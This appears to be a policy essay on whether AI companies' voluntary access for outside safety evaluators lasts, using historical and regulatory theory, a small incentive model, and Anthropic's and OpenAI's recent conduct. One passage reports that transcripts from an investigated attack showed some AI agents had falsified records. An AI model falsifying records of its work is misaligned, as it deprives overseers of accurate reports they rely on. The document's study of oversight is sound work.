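Evaluators' biggest gain has been in what they can publish. OpenAI could redact nearly anything from the August report on the Hugging Face attack, whereas METR can now dispute Anthropic's redactions in public. But the companies still choose their evaluators and face no legal penalty for turning one away. In Gujarat before the trial, the state could close a factory that submitted no audit, but factories hired auditors who reported what the factories wanted to hear. A penalty for refusing access may do little unless someone other than the company chooses the evaluators.

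### Promises that a ruler can break

Companies that promise access have much the same problem as kings who once borrowed money. In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) ask why anyone would lend to a ruler who could simply keep the money. A ruler can earn lenders' trust by keeping his promises until they come to expect it, or by accepting rules that he can't change without someone else's consent. They find that good behaviour alone very seldom lasted, because rulers under financial strain eventually broke their agreements.

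A king who expects to borrow again has a reason to repay, but that reason weakens when he finds a richer source of money. Edward I of England, for example, confiscated the wealth of the Jews once Italian merchants began operating on a larger scale. The reason to repay also weakens when a war threatens the king's throne, because future loans matter little to him if he may not be in power to receive them.

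After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change its agreements, and Parliament represented people with wealth to protect. Government borrowing grew more than tenfold in nine years. England was at war with France for most of that time, so the Crown also wanted more money. But lenders had to be willing to supply it, and the earlier Stuart kings often had to force people to lend.

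A developer that can find a friendlier evaluator has less to lose by shutting out a critical one. If it believes a competitor is about to overtake it for good, it may also care less about its reputation in two years' time. North and Weingast argue that institutions complement reputation by holding a ruler to his promises when reputation is too weak to do so.

This theory explains why access may end, while Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, gives a reason to worry about revocable access even if it never ends. He defines domination as exposure to someone else's power to interfere in one's choices more or less at will. If an employer could dismiss a worker for speaking out at election time but lets the worker speak freely, Pettit says the worker has latitude but not liberty, because the worker still needs the employer's goodwill. Korbak was in a similar position at OpenAI when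 he wrote that he was happy the company let him criticise it.

Pettit's argument applies less well to evaluators. He is most concerned with basic liberties, such as communicating with others and managing one's own affairs, and nobody has a general right to inspect a private company's models. He also distinguishes fear of interference from deference by people who want someone's patronage. An evaluator who softens a report in the hope of another invitation looks more like a person seeking patronage. One who softens it because the company could end the current visit is dominated in Pettit's sense. A contract that guarantees access for the whole visit can remove the threat of an early end, but only a change in who issues the invitations can remove the incentive to soften a report to get another one.

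Pettit also doesn't think that every such power needs a law to restrain it. Social norms or the prospect of disgrace may be enough to stop a powerful person from using it. His test is whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear the other's power. By that test, OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers did more damage than a redaction clause, because employees still can't tell which conversation with an outsider might get them fired.

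A third theory leaves more room for voluntary cooperation. In *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, Braithwaite argues that regulators get the best results as "Benign Big Guns", which can rely on persuasion because they have severe penalties in reserve and milder ones to try first. *Regulatory Theory* traces this idea from Braithwaite's 1982 article on self-regulation to *Responsive Regulation*, the 1992 book he wrote with Ian Ayres.

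Under this approach, a regulator begins with persuasion, moves to warnings and fines if the company cheats, and relaxes once the company cooperates again. Punishing everyone from the start would waste money on court cases and antagonise managers who meant to obey, while persuasion alone would let others take advantage. Chester Bowles, who worked on American price controls during the Second World War, estimated that 20% of firms would obey any rule and 5% would try to evade it. The other 75% would probably comply too, but only if the threat to punish the dishonest 5% was credible.

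The theory therefore allows for sincere openness. Some nursing homes made expensive improvements when inspectors asked, even in places where the authorities never prosecuted. But a regulator can't respond to cheating that it doesn't notice. A mine inspector can see that a roof lacks supports, whereas an AI regulator may not know that an internal model exists. The AI regulator needs routine access before it can decide how hard to press a developer.

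### A model of the decision to close access

A simple calculation shows why a company might welcome outsiders for years and then shut them out. In each period, the company gains *b* from being open, perhaps through public trust and useful advice, and loses *c* in staff time, security and minor embarrassment. It values a gain in the next period at only *d* times the same gain today. If an evaluator then comes close to a damaging finding, the company would gain *G* by closing access immediately.

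If closing access ends the arrangement for good, the company loses *b* − *c* in every later period. It stays open if

*d*(*b* − *c*)/(1 − *d*) ≥ *G*

With the invented numbers *b* = 3, *c* = 2 and *d* = 0.9, the left side is 0.9 × 1 ÷ 0.1 = 9. The company would tolerate a finding with *G* = 5 but would close access if *G* were 20. In the second case, a legal penalty for closing would keep access open only if its expected value were at least 11. A penalty that the company had only an even chance of paying, three periods later, would have to be about 30.

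A small change in *d* also makes a large difference. If the company starts to fear for its survival, like North and Weingast's wartime king, and *d* falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the left side falls from 9 to 4. The company would then close access even for the smaller finding.

The model predicts that companies will stay open through many mildly unwelcome findings but stop when a finding matters most. Facebook's treatment of the Ad Observatory fits this prediction. By Edelson's account, the company acted hours after learning that her team was studying disinformation about the Capitol attack.

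OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate the Hugging Face attack, the most serious incident it had disclosed. This seems to contradict the prediction, but OpenAI had already announced its role, so turning investigators away could not have kept the main fact secret. *G* was therefore smaller than the seriousness of the attack suggests. The value of being believed, *b*, was also unusually high, because few people would have trusted OpenAI's account alone.

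Anyone can make the model fit in this way after the fact by assuming that *b* was high whenever a company stayed open. It is fairer to test the model against what the public already knew. If the model is right, companies should be readier to admit outsiders after a public accident than before a hidden one comes to light. OpenAI's conduct only partly fits this prediction. It limited the inquiry to the attack and excluded its training, its safeguards and the full extent of the breach of its own systems. But it invited the investigators back and gave them the transcripts that showed some agents had falsified records, which the public did not know. OpenAI may not have known what the investigators would find, and an inconclusive report would have been less useful to it.

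METR's November review of Anthropic is further evidence against the strict prediction, because Anthropic allowed METR to publish a serious criticism of its August risk report, although Anthropic removed much of the supporting evidence. Companies can limit the subjects, delay the visit or redact the report long before they need to close access altogether. The model represents access as all or nothing, so it leaves out these partial restrictions, which are the most common response.

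The public record probably makes voluntary openness look more durable than it is. Outsiders can see a published report or a public expulsion, but they will rarely hear about an evaluator whom a company quietly decided not to invite back.

### Public attention and the threat of law

Publicity has made companies reverse decisions quickly. OpenAI dropped its secrecy terms for departing staff within days of Vox's report in 2024. Publicity can also lead a company to close down a body it set up, as Google did with its ethics council. But criticism of Facebook over the Ad Observatory did not give the researchers a right to return to the platform.

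Publicity works best on failures that people can understand quickly. A lifelong ban on criticising a former employer is easier to explain than a rule that Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, although the Transluce rule may keep more important information from the public. Altman's promise of "employee-like access" gave journalists a simple phrase to compare with OpenAI's later contracts. This is a good reason for companies to make specific promises and for evaluators to publish their terms.

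The threat of law has more lasting effects, but only while it remains credible. The companies that made the White House commitments in 2023 expected regulation to follow. Two and a half years later, Anthropic (2026) cited the anti-regulatory political climate as one reason for weakening its safety policy. A company that no longer expects regulation has less reason to offer a strong voluntary promise as a substitute.

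The European cases limit this argument, because a legal duty to share public data did not stop Meta from closing CrowdTangle or X from obstructing researchers. Meta did offer a replacement suited to the European rules, so the law may have preserved some access. Companies also have to believe the regulator will act soon enough to matter. Short and Toffel's study of American plants likewise suggests that regular inspection does more good than an occasional threat.

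### Rivals and Anthropic's pledge to pause

Companies can prompt their rivals to behave better. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's within a few months of its first policy in September 2023, and Altman matched Amodei's offer to embedded evaluators the same day. But companies find it easier to copy an announcement than its more demanding terms, and OpenAI's contracts gave its evaluators less access than METR had at Anthropic.

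Competition can also weaken a promise. Anthropic's original policy publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. This implied that it would pause if its safeguards were not ready. The pledge is a useful test case for safety promises that companies write for themselves and can rewrite, although it did not concern access for outsiders.

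The pledge always had an exception. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund explain that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The second version broadened this to cover a rival about to cross one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many people still thought the pledge was binding, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct them.

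On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it now promises to delay development or release in two situations. The first is when it has a significant lead with a highly capable model and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and its own safety measures are worse than theirs. It has not promised to wait if it is level with a careless competitor.

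Anthropic gave several reasons. It had found that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. For instance, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Governments had also moved slowly. And Anthropic thought that one company might be unable to provide the safeguards needed for more advanced models. It cited a report in which RAND, an American research organisation, judged protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

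Its main argument was that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member wrote that the company preferred flexible responses to binding itself in advance, but a binding commitment is useful only if the company expects to want to break it.

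Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It withdrew its promise to pause before it had to choose between a costly pause and openly breaking its word. Williams and Freund think this was better than keeping a promise that Anthropic would not have honoured. They also point out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. These are good arguments for changing the pledge, but Williams and Freund also worry that Anthropic could now publish a report admitting to an unacceptable risk, release the model anyway and attract far less attention than if it had broken a pledge to pause.

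Anthropic promised more information in return. It now publishes a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some internal ones. It must obtain an outside review if a report covers a model above a very high capability threshold and leaves out information that an outside safety researcher would need. Reviewers may criticise Anthropic's reasoning and its redactions, and they should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their success. But Anthropic decides whether a report meets the conditions for a compulsory review. METR published reviews of two parts of the August report, on 20 October and 5 November.

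Anthropic can also change these promises. Its board must approve a new version after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another part of the company's governance, but Anthropic need not publish it before the day it takes effect. Anthropic lists three further versions between early April and late May 2026. The technology changes quickly, so frequent revision is not necessarily a bad sign, but outsiders have no guaranteed chance to object before a revision applies.

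The policy contains a strong argument for binding oversight. Anthropic writes that the best solution is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant frontier developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate, perhaps through national regulation. A shared rule would let a careful company bear the costs of safety without falling behind. Competition may erode openness to evaluators more slowly than a commitment to pause, because an embedded evaluator needs desks, laptops and staff time, whereas a pause could cost months of sales. But access will become more expensive if companies agree to delay releases until evaluators have finished.

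### Security risks, share sales and staff

A security risk is a good reason to stop a particular test. Anthropic suspended outside hacking tests for that reason in July, and outside testing had resumed by the end of August. Facebook cited privacy when it expelled the Ad Observatory, but its explanation did not hold up when examined. It said it had offered the researchers data in a way that protected privacy, but they considered that data inadequate. A company with a real security concern should be able to say what would allow access to resume.

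Governments can also narrow access for security reasons. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* cites a report that the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to its Mythos model, apparently because officials feared that the wrong people could gain access to its hacking abilities. The request concerned access in general, not just access for evaluators. But officials who worry about dangerous models spreading may not always want more outsiders to have access to them, even if other officials want better tests.

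A damaging report costs a company much more if it comes out just before a public share sale. If the company plans to sell $40 billion of shares and the report lowers the price by 5%, the company will raise $2 billion less. If the same report came out a year earlier, the company would have time to fix the problems and the price would have time to recover. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when it cut much of METR's evidence from the November review.

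The evidence does not show that the sale caused the cuts. Anthropic had given METR its widest access a few weeks earlier, and it gave both safety and commercial reasons for the cuts. A share sale can encourage openness, because investors want to know about risks and American securities law penalises companies that mislead them. OpenAI's restructuring had a similar effect, because the company needed two attorneys general not to oppose it and accepted enforceable conditions. Of all the factors proposed to affect whether openness lasts, an approaching share sale has the least direct evidence for or against it.

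Staff can help openness last if the company needs them and they are free to speak. OpenAI's researchers helped the Hugging Face investigators make sense of the data. At Anthropic, ordinary staff may read the unredacted risk reports, so they can object if the public version leaves out something important. The company has also promised to protect people who report breaches of its policy. But Google's employees, who had as much leverage as any staff in these cases, used it to end the company's outside ethics council. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed supported outside scrutiny and could not protect themselves. OpenAI signed its four agreements with evaluators six weeks after news of their dismissal, so staff influence is not always necessary for access to continue.

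### Where binding institutions fail

A law does not guarantee that outsiders will learn what they need to know. An evaluator that fears losing access and a regulator that fears losing an industry can both go easy on a company. California's lawsuit shows that a government can act against companies its budget depends on, but one suit does not show that it will do so consistently. Legislators could make regulatory capture harder by letting public-interest groups join negotiations between a regulator and a company and see the relevant documents. The groups could then object to a lenient settlement. But trade secrets would limit what they could see, and companies might try to win them over too.

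Delay weakens even a regulator that industry has not captured. The Commission took two years to fine X, while the Hugging Face investigators published within four weeks of agreeing terms. Regulators can shorten the delay by acting before they finish an investigation. The Commission can order a provider to keep a model off the market in urgent cases, and a Berlin court used an emergency procedure to order X to provide election data. Acting early also makes mistakes more likely, because officials have incomplete evidence.

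Expertise is harder to create by law, but specialists can do little without legal power. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute could not properly test the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards, so outsiders had to take OpenAI's word that they worked. More specialists would not have solved this unless they also had enough time with the final version and OpenAI had a duty to respond to their findings.

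Legislatures can also repeal laws. North and Weingast wrote about governments that broke their own promises, so we can't assume from their theory that an oversight law will last. A government that believes it is in a desperate technological race with another country may give as little weight to the future as a king at war. It could weaken its safety laws just when its developers are taking the greatest risks.

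Changing a law is still slower and more public than changing a company policy. The EU's Digital Omnibus took about eight months to pass, whereas Anthropic needed only its board's approval to change its safety policy.

North and Weingast argue that a constitution lasts only if the main parties have a reason to uphold it after they agree to it. England's lenders wanted Parliament to keep restraining the Crown. An AI oversight law would need comparable defenders, who might include insurers that rely on audit reports, businesses that buy AI systems and developers that have already paid to comply. A company that has built a good monitoring system has a reason to oppose repeal, because repeal would let its competitors avoid the expense of building one.

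### Mixed designs

The law can require access without making government employees do all the work. Under Braithwaite's "enforced self-regulation", as *Regulatory Theory* describes it, businesses play an important part in regulation, but the state sets and enforces the norms and monitors compliance. For AI, a public body could grant a right of entry to private evaluators who have the technical skill.

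Existing rules contain parts of this design. Illinois's audit law, which covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, will require them to publish a summary of each audit, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). But the law lets developers choose their auditors, and the EU's code of practice secures access for evaluators only at companies that sign it.

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit American public companies. The government would approve the new body's standards, and the body could take away a careless auditor's accreditation. Common terms would make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor. People moving between AI companies and audit firms would have to wait before starting the new job. An audit's conclusions would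 expire when the developer changed something they depended on, so a company could not keep citing an audit of a system it had replaced.

This would reduce the pressure on evaluators only if the body also assigned them, since a developer could otherwise choose the most lenient one on the list. The developer could still object to a conflict of interest. The body would have to explain its decision and allow an appeal, or developers could reasonably complain that it was favouring certain evaluators just as they had.

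Pooled funding would complete the separation of evaluators from developers. Developers could pay a fee based on revenue into a common fund, which would pay the assigned evaluators. For example, a 0.05% fee on companies with $100 billion in combined revenue would raise $50 million a year. METR raised more than that in six months, so the sum would be useful but not enormous. The fund should cover computing as well as salaries, because even evaluators that refuse payment from developers currently rely on them for free model use.

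Adan and colleagues studied 12 African evaluation projects and counted an evaluator as fully controlling its resources only if the provider could not withdraw them at will during the funded period. By this standard, a grant gives an evaluator more control than free computing credits from a company. Projects that controlled their test design but not their resources never achieved more than partial independence. The sample is small and comes from a different setting, but evaluators depend on a developer in the same way when it supplies their computing.

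Pooling also has dangers, because the largest companies would pay most of the money and might demand the most influence over the fund. A legislature can set the fee by formula and keep company representatives off the committee that assigns evaluators, but it can't as easily stop the companies from lobbying for a lower fee after a critical report. The fund would therefore need enough reserves to pay for several years of work.

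Fixed-term contracts are the easiest part of a mixed design to introduce now, because they need no new law. METR designed its spring risk review to be repeated regularly instead of being tied to model releases. A three-year contract could require two reviews a year and prevent the company from cancelling the second because it disliked the first. In the third year, though, the evaluator would again be hoping for renewal. Letting another body decide on renewal would help, as would starting the next evaluator's contract before the current one ends.

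An evaluator may hesitate to sue a company that breaks such a contract. The company could instead deposit money with a third party and lose it automatically if it ended access early without an agreed security reason. In the invented example above, where the company would gain 20 and lose only 9 by closing access, a certain and immediate loss of 11 would be enough to keep access open, whereas a fine that might arrive after a long court case had to be nearly three times as large. The deposit would not stop a company from cooperating slowly or hiding a system the evaluator had not heard of, so the contract would also need to include powers to demand records. A law would be needed for companies that refuse to sign.

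A legal minimum could lead companies to offer nothing more. Anthropic says it already publishes more about its safety goals than existing law requires, which suggests that companies won't necessarily stop at the minimum. Legislators could let developers try wider forms of access, then require every developer to adopt the ones that work. That would also reduce the competitive disadvantage for the company that tried them first.
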